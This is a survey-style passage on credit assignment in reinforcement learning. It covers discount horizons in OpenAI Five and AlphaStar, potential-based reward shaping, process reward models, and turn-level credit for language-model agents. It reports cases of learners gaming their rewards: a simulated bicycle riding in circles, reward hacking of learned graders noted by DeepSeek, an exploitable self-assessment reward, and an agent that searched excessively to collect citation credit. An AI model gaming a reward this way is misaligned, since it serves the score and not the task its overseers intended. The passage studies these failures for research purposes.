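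A drawback of looking n steps ahead is that the learner judges an action partly by what happened over the next n steps, even if the later recorded actions were bad ones it would not repeat. Action chunking, which Li, Zhou and Levine developed for reinforcement learning in 2025, avoids this by having the learner choose several actions at once and estimate the value of the whole group. With groups of five, a 1,000-step task needs a chain of 200 estimates. As Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL*, this shortens the chain only by a constant factor, so a task ten times as long still needs a chain ten times as long.

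Divide-and-conquer methods do better in principle. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, apply the idea to tasks in which the learner has to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible. If the value of reaching a goal d steps away is γᵈ, then the value of going from s to g through a midpoint w is

V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The learner combines pairs of short journeys into longer ones, then combines those in the same way. In the ideal case, 12 rounds of doubling cover a journey of 4,096 steps.

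Park and colleagues tested their method on the maze and the two button puzzles, with the billion-step datasets. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One-step | Monte Carlo | Divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

The method did no better than n-step updates when the researchers tuned n separately for each task, so its advantage was that it didn't need this tuning. It might help more on much longer tasks, where even the best n leaves a long chain of updates, but these experiments don't show that.

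The method has to learn short journeys accurately before it can use them in long ones, so it gives them more weight in training. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a stricter version that repeatedly splits each journey at its midpoint and trains on the shortest pieces first. A 1,000-step journey has only about 10 levels of splits, which reduces how many times errors can build on each other. The splitting doesn't reduce the amount of training, because the number of pieces still grows in proportion to the journey's length.

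Luck causes a more serious problem. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter that sends the learner, with equal probability, to a place one step from the goal or a place ten steps away. Because the recorded data contains a lucky journey of two steps, divide and conquer treats the goal as two steps away, although the true value corresponds to about 6.4 steps with γ at 0.99. More data would not help, because the method treats a lucky result as something the learner can choose.

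To fix this, they bring back one-step bootstrapping and use it alongside divide and conquer. Bootstrapping averages over lucky and unlucky results, and it also provides estimates for pairs of places that never appear in the same recording.

| Tasks | One-step alone | Divide and conquer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with random teleporters | 27.7% | 32.5% | 42.2% |
| Mazes with only short recordings | 9.2% | 9.8% | 35.2% |

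In the second group, the learner had to join up to eight short recordings to reach a goal, and each method did badly on its own. Estimates for places that no recording connects still depend on chains of one-step updates, so the old problem could return on longer routes. Both studies also rely on the structure of goal-reaching tasks. Park and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can work for tasks with general rewards, such as increasing a company's profits over several years.

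### Language models with and without a value function

The first widely used method for training language models on human preferences did have a learned value function. As Zhang recounts, PPO used one to set an expected score for each token. Many trainers later dropped it in favour of GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

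If two of eight attempts succeed, each token in the successful attempts gets a credit of about +1.73, and each token in the failed ones gets about −0.58.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the change: a value function as large as the language model takes a lot of memory, makes training less stable, and gives badly biased estimates on long tasks with rare rewards. Cheikhi and Russo's result suggests a further reason. A language model's situation is usually the whole text so far, and two different texts never become the same later, so bootstrapping can save data only if the network recognizes that different texts put the model in similar positions.

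Without a value function, the baseline also stays fixed as the task progresses. Suppose an agent shopping online has a 25% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance once it has found the right product. GRPO compares the outcome with the same task-wide average at every step, so it gives the routine clicks at the end as much credit as the search that found the product.

Tan and colleagues try to give different steps different credit without training a separate value function. After a successful attempt, they show the model the result and measure the probability it then assigns to each action. Actions with a higher probability than the average for that attempt get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success on a simulated shopping site from 66.1% to 73.8%, and on household tasks described in text from 77.6% to 91.4%. These are gains in final performance, and the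 model still gets no credit until the outcome is known.

Another option is to estimate the value of a point partway through a task by running several new attempts from there. Zhang notes that this needs an exact copy of the situation. Giving the model the same text again does not restore a website or program that the model has changed, and the true effect of an action may depend on things that aren't in the text.

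Some developers have gone back to learned value functions. In *VAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance first trained the value function on complete returns, so that it was reasonably accurate before it guided the language model. They continued to train it with λ at 1 (no bootstrapping), because a reward thousands of tokens away would otherwise barely affect the value estimates for the early tokens. To judge the model's actions, they used a lower λ, which they raised for longer answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.4 on a 2024 mathematics competition, more than 10 points above earlier results for the same base model without a learned value function. The system included several other changes, so the value function may not account for the whole difference.

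## Discounting distant rewards, and the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

A learner that bootstraps can update before a task ends, but information about a distant reward still has to pass back through many estimates. Designers can limit this distance by lowering the discount factor γ, which makes the learner largely ignore rewards more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away. Some do this to make learning easier, even when they care about the whole task.

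### What a shorter discount horizon gains and loses

A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value, so its weight halves every

ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69 / (1−γ)

steps. The table gives this half-life in game time for a program that makes 7.5 decisions a second, the rate at which OpenAI's Dota 2 program played.

| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
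| 0.99 | 13 seconds | 9 seconds | practically zero |
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 26% |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 49% |

Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a learner with little data can find a better policy by planning with a shorter discount horizon, even when the designer judges the policy on the long task. Their learner estimates the rules of a small game from limited experience, then plans as if the estimates were correct. The further ahead it plans, the more its errors add up. In their upper limit on the loss, the part due to limited data is at least 100 times smaller with a discount factor γ of 0.9 than with 0.99. However, a lower γ makes the learner undervalue distant rewards. More data reduces the estimation error but not this undervaluation, so the best γ rises as data accumulates.

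Undervaluing distant rewards matters most when an early loss leads to a larger gain much later. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 points 300 steps later. With γ at 0.99, the gain counts for only 0.49 points, so the learner rejects a worthwhile action, and more data won't change that. With γ at 0.999, the gain counts for 7.4 points, so the learner takes the action. Because the gain is ten times the loss, any discount horizon longer than about 130 steps is enough, which is less than half the actual delay.

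Rewarding early progress can also make the investment worthwhile. If the designer adds 2 points for a milestone at step 50, that reward alone is worth 1.2 points after discounting with γ at 0.99, which is enough to outweigh the investment.

### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, combined a fairly short discount horizon with many early rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training in detail. Five copies of one neural network each controlled one of the team's five characters, called heroes. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and it bought items according to hand-written rules.

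A Dota 2 game lasted about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. Over ten months of training, the team raised the discount horizon from 60 seconds to 840 seconds (14 minutes), just under a third of a typical game. With the 60-second horizon, a reward five minutes away counted for less than 1% of its full value. Cotra's estimates of two minutes and of five to ten minutes both fall between the initial and final horizons.

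The program updated its network on much shorter stretches of play. The machines running the games sent in data every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and the value function estimated the return from the rest of the game. With λ set to 0.95 for advantage estimation, the estimated advantage of each action depended mainly on how the value estimates changed over the next few seconds.

Berner and colleagues had first tried waiting for whole games to finish, which could take up to two hours. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and they found that updates based on the old data were "often useless or destructive". Even a few minutes of extra delay slowed training significantly. A long episode can therefore hurt learning because its data is out of date when it arrives.

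A side experiment suggests that bootstrapping can carry information across a whole game. The researchers trained part of the network to predict the winner from half-minute segments, although only the last segment of each game contained the result. For every other segment, the training target was the network's own prediction at the segment's end. The predictions became fairly accurate. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, a 38-minute game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%.

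### Rewards along the way

Winning was only one of about twenty events that earned a reward or penalty. The team wrote the list at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 |
| Losing one's hero | −1 |
| Gaining 100 units of gold | 0.6 |
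| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 |

The agents received two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as it took damage. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn more of every kind of reward, so OpenAI multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth only about 1.3, well below the 5 for winning. Each hero also lost the average reward of the opposing team, so players could not raise both sides' scores by cooperating.

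With this reward list, the feedback on a typical action probably came well within the discount horizon. Hilton and colleagues speculate that γ sets only an upper limit on a task's horizon, and that the horizon itself depends on how long rewards take to follow the actions the learner is currently working on. A learner practising how to collect gold gets feedback within seconds, even with a discount horizon of 14 minutes.

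The team also did a small run without the intermediate rewards, in which it rewarded the program only for winning or losing and set the discount horizon to about an hour. The program reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating on which a player about 8 points ahead wins 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The program needed much more experience to learn than one trained with intermediate rewards and a three-minute horizon. The test changed the rewards and the horizon together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

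An earlier experiment on the one-on-one version of the game gives a rough estimate of how much training the intermediate rewards saved. According to OpenAI (2018), a program rewarded only for the result trained about ten times more slowly. It still reached semi-professional level, though that was below the level of the company's best one-on-one program.

### Testing longer horizons

Berner and colleagues tested whether the program could use distant rewards by taking a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons. They started with a skilled version because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Versions trained with longer horizons won more often against the starting version, up to the longest horizon tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller.

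This is good evidence that the short horizon was limiting the program's performance by then. It also fits Jiang's result that the best γ rises with the amount of data, although the experiment did not compare horizons at the start of training.

The last increase, to 14 minutes, may not have been necessary. After the match, the team trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, with a three-minute horizon for the first 20 days and six minutes after that. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and took about a fifth as much computation to train. Because Rerun avoided ten months of changes to the rules and the network, this result doesn't show that six minutes is better than 14. But a six-minute horizon, about an eighth of a typical game, was enough for play at that level.

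OpenAI cited the program's strategy as further evidence of long-term planning. Like professional teams, the program gave up chances to collect gold so that it could attack towers and control more of the map. This evidence is weaker, because the program received a separate reward for destroying a tower. A program that looked only a few minutes ahead could learn to make the same choice.

### The price in experience

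OpenAI (2019) reported that its program had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself by the time of the OG match. That is roughly half a billion games, or over 13,000 times as much as someone would play in ten years at eight hours a day. The company had expected to need new methods, such as planning at several levels of detail, but found that it mainly needed more scale.

The simulator made this possible. It ran games on between 80,000 and 172,800 processors, at about half normal speed so that more could run at once. This accounted for roughly 30% of the cost.

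Reusing old data could not substitute for playing new games. In small early runs, using each piece of experience two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it about six times stopped the program from becoming competent. Other algorithms make better use of stored data, so this was partly a limitation of PPO.

Hilton and colleagues crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of one-on-one Dota 2 to play as well as, by extrapolation, a network of unlimited size would after 5 billion steps. By their estimate, that is 100 to 1,000 times less play than the network would need. They warn that people bring a lot of existing knowledge to the game, while the networks started from nothing, and they expect pretraining to narrow the gap.

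Hilton and colleagues found an even larger gap than Dota 2's, about 10,000-fold, in StarPilot, where players get a point as soon as they destroy an enemy. They think much of that gap comes from having to learn to recognize objects on the screen. Poor data efficiency therefore also affects tasks with quick feedback, so a forecaster shouldn't attribute all of Dota 2's gap to its long games.

### AlphaStar and StarCraft II

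DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a very high level of play in StarCraft II without discounting. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. The main reward came only at the end and was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers applied no discount because they wanted the reward to reflect the true goal of winning, however long it took.

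AlphaStar learned a value function with TD(λ), so it still did not have to judge every action by the final result. During training, the function's input also included the opponent's observations. When a player attacks and loses, the attack may have been a bad decision, or the player may have met an army they could not have known about. The opponent's observations help to tell these cases apart.

Vinyals and colleagues added a method called the upgoing policy update. It scores each action by what actually happened next, for as long as the later actions look at least as good as average. From the first worse action on, it uses the value estimate for the rest of the game instead. For example, if AlphaStar builds a strong economy and then wastes its army, the loss does not count against the actions that built the economy.

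Exploration was the harder problem. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. The researchers therefore began with 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of play if each game lasted ten minutes. A version that only copied the people in these games ranked above 84% of human players.

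Human games continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning in two ways:

- It received a penalty when its choices moved away from those of the version that had copied people.
- In some games, it also earned pseudo-rewards for following a strategy from a human game. One compared its first 20 buildings and units with the human player's, and others compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game.

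The pseudo-rewards gave AlphaStar feedback on how well it was following a plan, whether or not it won. Unlike OpenAI's reward list, they did not require anyone to assign a value to each unit or building.

Playing only against itself could also have made AlphaStar cycle through strategies, since one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The researchers instead trained a league of 12 programs. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat a wide range of opponents. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for them in the whole league. The main exploiters and any struggling main agents often played opponents near their own level, because those games provide the most information.

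The researchers measured each part's contribution in smaller experiments that used one map and one race. Within each group, each row adds its part to those in the rows above, except the opponent's view, which they tested separately. The win rates are against fixed opponents.

| Part added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Value learning (win rate)** | | |
| TD(λ) for the value function | 49% | 73% |
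| Upgoing policy update | 73% | 82% |
| Opponent's view for the value function | 22% | 82% |
| **Human data (Elo)** | | |
| Starting from human play | 149 | 1,020 |
| Penalty for moving away from human play | 1,020 | 1,400 |
| Human strategies and pseudo-rewards | 1,400 | 1,540 |
| **League (Elo)** | | |
| Main exploiters | 1,540 | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,693 | 1,824 |

Without human data, AlphaStar scored well below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. A longer run might have done better, since these experiments lasted only 10 billion steps. Copying people without any reinforcement learning gave a rating of 936, and adding reinforcement learning without the penalty raised it by only 84 points. Human data was therefore useful throughout training as well as at the start.

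The opponent's view made a very large difference to the value function, but trainers may not have comparable information outside a game. Developers training a model to run a business, for example, can't look up a competitor's private plans after each decision, so the model would have to learn from noisier value estimates.

AlphaStar also used a lot of experience. DeepMind, quoted by bit-tech, said that each agent in an earlier version, trained for 14 days, had up to 200 years of play. The final version trained for 44 days, and Vinyals and colleagues report a processing speed that implies very roughly 1,000 years per agent, or over 10,000 years for all twelve. Cotra's count of 400,000 subjective years is much higher, probably because she counted differently.

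### What forecasters can infer

The two programs support the claim that an agent can learn a long task without waiting until the end for feedback. OpenAI Five reached world-champion level with a discount horizon much shorter than a game, and both programs used value estimates to learn before a game was over. But the discount factor alone is a poor guide to how quickly useful feedback arrives. AlphaStar had no discount, so a forecaster who measured its horizon by γ would have to use the full ten minutes of a game.

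Cotra's formula gives a rough check on the horizon a forecaster should have used for Dota 2. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters. With Cotra's central α of 0.8 and the K from her video-game example, a network of that size needs about 6.2 billion samples.

| Horizon charged for each sample | Years of play the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| Full game, 45 minutes | 530,000 |
| Final discount horizon, 14 minutes | 165,000 |
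| 3 minutes | 35,000 |
| Initial discount horizon, 1 minute | 12,000 |

OpenAI Five used about 45,000 years of experience, and Rerun's batch size and number of updates imply roughly 7,500. Using a full game as the horizon would therefore have overestimated the experience needed about 12-fold for OpenAI Five and 70-fold for Rerun. The formula's constants could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so this comparison can't distinguish a three-minute horizon from a 14-minute one, but it does suggest that a full game was too long a horizon to use.

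More recent work still needs large amounts of simulated play. The Craftax program that Zheng and colleagues trained in 2026 played 135 billion frames. Language model training often omits discounting, as in GRPO.

The result is harder to extend to tasks that can't be simulated easily. OpenAI acknowledged that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. A million copies of a program, each playing at normal speed, could play 45,000 years of Dota 2 in about 16 days, but developers can't copy a real company's customers.

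## Shaped rewards and step-by-step grading

When developers can't run a task millions of times, they can try to help the learner get more information from each attempt by rewarding progress along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. A good extra reward shows the learner within a step or two whether an action helped, however long the task is, but a bad one trains it to pursue a different goal.

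### Paying for progress without changing the goal

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example of this problem. A program learning to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because part of each circle took it towards the goal. In a similar example from Brown University course slides (2024), a robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball can earn more from that than from scoring.

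Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each situation that estimates how promising it is. For every step from situation s to situation s′, the learner then receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this never changes which policy is best, whatever Φ the designer chooses.

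The proof works because the extra rewards cancel out. Over three steps, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for the situations in the middle cancel. If Φ is zero whenever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle has four possible positions in a row. Each move left or right loses 1 point, and the step from the last position to the goal earns 100. There is no discounting. The table compares two ways of rewarding moves to the right when the bicycle starts at the far left. One adds a bonus of 3 points for every move right. The other uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position, so a move right adds 3 points and a move left subtracts 3.

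| Route | Original reward | With bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten moves back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the bonus, the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth and never reaching the goal. The potential adds 9 points to every route that reaches the goal, so the shortest route is still the best.

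Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers, for example, did not have this guarantee. A designer who uses such rewards has to know more about the task to be sure they are safe.

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential won't change which policy is best, but not that it will speed up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the bicycle example, the values of the four positions are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as the potential, every move to the right earns 0 and every move to the left earns −2. The learner can therefore choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, which cuts the feedback horizon to a single step.

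But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem. Shaping means the learner doesn't have to wait for the outcome, but the designer has to measure progress, which is also difficult. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and how much data it saves depends on how good the guess is.

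Shaped rewards can speed up learning even when they are based on a rough guess. In one of the 1999 experiments, a learner had to cross a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers based the potential on an estimate of the number of moves left, which was the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This sped up learning, and so did a potential half as large. A comparable measure is much harder to find for a research project or a new business, where nobody can count the steps remaining. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling also describe the need for a well-defined potential as a limit on the method.

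### Grading the steps of a solution

Trainers can grade each step of a language model's written reasoning. The score for a step is called a process reward, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. A process reward model is a network trained to score the steps automatically. Zhang argues that these models are a form of credit assignment, since they divide the credit for a result among the steps that led to it.

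*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, was an early comparison of grading each step with grading only the final answer. On school-level problems, the two methods led to similar error rates in the final answers, and grading only the answer required less labelling. But getting correct steps as well as correct answers required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Compared with earlier work, the best results reduced final-answer errors from 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

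Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. Each model then ranked up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process model's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when the researchers favoured convincing wrong solutions.

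These results helped make process rewards popular, but they provide little evidence about the cost of training on long tasks. Uesato and colleagues found that process rewards had no clear advantage in final answers, and Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Human labels are also expensive. Zhang describes an automatic alternative called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue a solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. With eight continuations per step, a 20-step solution requires 160 continuations. If they are half as long as a full solution on average, labelling one solution takes as much computation as writing 80 full solutions.

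A score based on the chance of success can also reward pointless steps. If a model has a 90% chance of solving an easy problem, a pointless step leaves that chance at 90% and still gets a high score. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur and colleagues, therefore scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 60% scores 0.3, and a pointless step scores 0.

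Setlur and colleagues measure this change with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak for the problem, because its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it succeeds even after a bad step or fails even after a good one. They trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress and used the predictions as an additional reward. They reported that reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards alone, and that accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points.

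This is among the most direct measurements of how much data step-by-step grading saves. It counts the samples used in reinforcement learning, so a full count would add the prover's attempts. Even without them, a sixfold saving is small compared with the millionfold gap between Cotra's short and long horizons. But mathematics solutions are short compared with the tasks in her long range, and the saving could be larger where each attempt contains more decisions.

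Scoring progress is a form of potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. The scores for a whole solution therefore add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start. If a network estimates that chance at each point and the trainer scores each step by the change in the estimate, the network's mistakes cancel in the total, as long as the trainer uses the true result at the end. If the network predicts each step's progress directly, its mistakes can add up, and a learner may find ways to exploit them.

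### DeepSeek's reasons for using outcomes alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely with outcome rewards. Its technical report listed process reward models among the approaches that had not worked well, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
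- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the learner finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged their benefits too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning.

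R1-Zero, a version that learned from automatic checks of its answers and their format, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, so step scores were clearly not essential for tasks of that length. Zhang suggests that giving every token the same credit works reasonably well in such tasks because a solution contains few critical decisions for its length. If so, there is less reason to expect the same success from an agent that makes a hundred separate decisions, each changing a website or a program.

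### Whether a final score holds enough information

A final score may contain more information about individual steps than common training methods extract. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from step scores by at most a factor that grows as a power of the horizon. The main condition is that the data covers the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take.

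Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the final score is the share of steps done correctly. Random choices produce a perfect attempt only about once in a million. But even without a perfect attempt, the learner can compare the average score of attempts that took one option at a given step with the average for those that took the other. With 400 random attempts, the expected difference at each step is more than four standard errors, so the learner would very probably get all 20 steps right.

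The theorem leaves the question open for a forecaster, because a polynomial factor can still make training unaffordable. In the same example, a score for every step would reveal all 20 correct options in a single attempt. Outcome feedback needs hundreds of times as many attempts, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. That is far better than the exponential growth researchers had feared. But if the factor were the square of the horizon, for example, a hundred-step task would need 10,000 times as many attempts.

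The condition on the data matters just as much. If the 20-step task, like the combination lock, rewarded only a perfect attempt, random data would almost never include the later situations on the successful path, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. The result is about credit assignment, so process rewards may still be very useful for exploration.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms. One likely example is that GRPO gives every step equal credit. They also proved that any policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal process reward when the learner can check results or run new attempts from partway through. This supports Setlur and colleagues' use of a prover that is not very good at the task, because even a mediocre policy's chances of success make a safe potential.

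### Credit for each turn of a long agent task

Several methods from 2026 try to extract this information from outcomes without human labels or a separately trained grader. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions that require a long series of document searches. After each search or page view, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything found so far, and the method measures how likely that copy is to produce the correct answer. It calculates

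d = −(average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens) + 0.1

so d is large while the answer still looks unlikely. The credit for a turn is

log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

A turn that halves d earns about 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. These credits cancel as they do with a potential, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless searches. The guarantee is weaker than in the 1999 theorem because the final d varies between attempts. An agent could in principle earn credit by ending with documents that make the right answer easy to guess and then giving a wrong one, so the method also keeps the outcome reward.

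A search often returns only a list of links, and the useful information appears when the agent opens one. The method therefore averages the credit for progress over a turn and the two that follow it. A moderate look-ahead worked best, giving the smaller model a score of 35.6%, compared with 30.0% without any credit for progress. With the longest look-ahead tested, the score fell to 28.9%, probably because turns got credit for later progress that had little to do with them.

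Tan and colleagues' hindsight method, by contrast, shows the model the successful result and gives more credit to actions to which the model then assigns a higher probability. Scoring the actions took about 8.3% of training time, because the model only has to read existing text. Agents trained this way finished shopping tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for agents trained with GRPO.

A third approach asks the agent to say which of its own turns mattered. In Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, the agent summarizes its work whenever its history gets too long, and cites the earlier turns that produced important evidence. In a successful attempt, the cited turns get extra credit. The method then compares several attempts at the same question:

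- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, its credit goes up further.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, it gets a larger penalty.

The table compares each method with training that gives every turn the same credit. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The studies used different training data and test questions, so their BrowseComp-Plus scores cannot be compared with each other.

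| Study | Model size (parameters) | Task | Same credit for every turn | Separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Tao and colleagues | 30 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 8 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 32.1% | 40.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 32 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Online shopping | 56.8% | 68.5% |
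| Tan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Household tasks | 72.8% | 87.0% |

The gains are consistent, but the computation saved is harder to estimate. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the larger model did better after 160 updates with separate credit than the outcome-only baseline did after 200, a saving of at least a fifth in updates. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because the smaller model's attempts grew longer early in training and the frozen copy has to score every turn. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Another outcome-only algorithm, GSPO, reached 39.7% with the 30-billion-parameter model, which halves the advantage of separate credit.

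The table compares Yin and colleagues' method with a baseline that also summarizes its history, since summaries help by themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 39 turns per question with separate credit and 41 without, so it gained 10 points with about the same amount of interaction. The 8-billion-parameter model took 38 turns with separate credit and 13 without, which could account for some of its gain. The test had only 83 questions, so 10 points are about eight more correct answers, although the researchers averaged three training runs.

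Tan and colleagues have the best case for a gain at nearly equal compute, because their hindsight method adds little overhead and its attempts are shorter. But they copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper that used the same settings. Their method also did only slightly better than GiGPO, an existing method that compares what happened when different attempts passed through the same situation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the hindsight method completed 91.4% of household tasks and GiGPO completed 90.8%.

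GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO in both of Tao and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus comparisons, scoring 27.7% with the smaller model and 33.0% with the larger one. An agent in a simulated house often returns to the same situation, but two agents searching a large collection of documents rarely see exactly the same thing. The result fits Cheikhi and Russo's finding that data from different attempts helps most when the attempts pass through the same situations.

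All these methods also need a result to work backwards from. Tao and colleagues need a short answer that the trainers already know, and they doubt that their method would work as well for a program spread over several files, where many answers could be correct. For a year-long project, the trainers would still have to wait a year for the outcome before assigning any credit.

### What graders cost and how learners exploit them

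Trainers could avoid that wait by having a model judge the work as it happens. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a short assessment of its progress before each action. It earned 0.1 for a positive assessment, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for a negative one, on top of a reward of about 1 for success.

This reward is easy to exploit, because ten favourable assessments are worth as much as completing the task. It is also not potential-based, so the theorem does not cover it. Wang and colleagues limited the risk by changing the weight of the assessments during training. The weight was zero for the first 40 updates, rose to its full value over the next ten, and fell back to zero between updates 70 and 80, so the agent finished training with success as the only reward.

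Much of the benefit came from writing the assessments rather than from the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success in online shopping rose from 71.9% to 77.3% when the agent wrote assessments that did not affect its reward, and to 78.1% when they did. The reward mattered more in household tasks, where success rose from 86.7% to 91.4% with assessments alone and to 96.9% with the reward as well. Without the assessments-only condition, the gains would have seemed to come from denser feedback, when they came partly from giving the model more room to think.

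A grader can also be trained without labels for individual steps. *HISR* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) used GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, to divide each attempt into parts that correspond to subgoals, then trained a small network to score each part so that the scores add up to the final result. However, many sets of scores are consistent with any single attempt. A result of 1 could be 0.9 for planning and 0.1 for carrying out the plan, or the reverse, so the network needs many different attempts to learn which is closer to the truth.

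When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for turns that only failed attempts cited, their 8-billion-parameter model appeared to exploit the reward. It began to search excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer, probably because it was pursuing the extra credit for cited turns. Its score dropped from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below the 27.7% it reached with ordinary GRPO, so a badly designed intermediate reward can be worse than none. Tao and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 35.6% to 31.1%, when they gave the turn credits too much weight.

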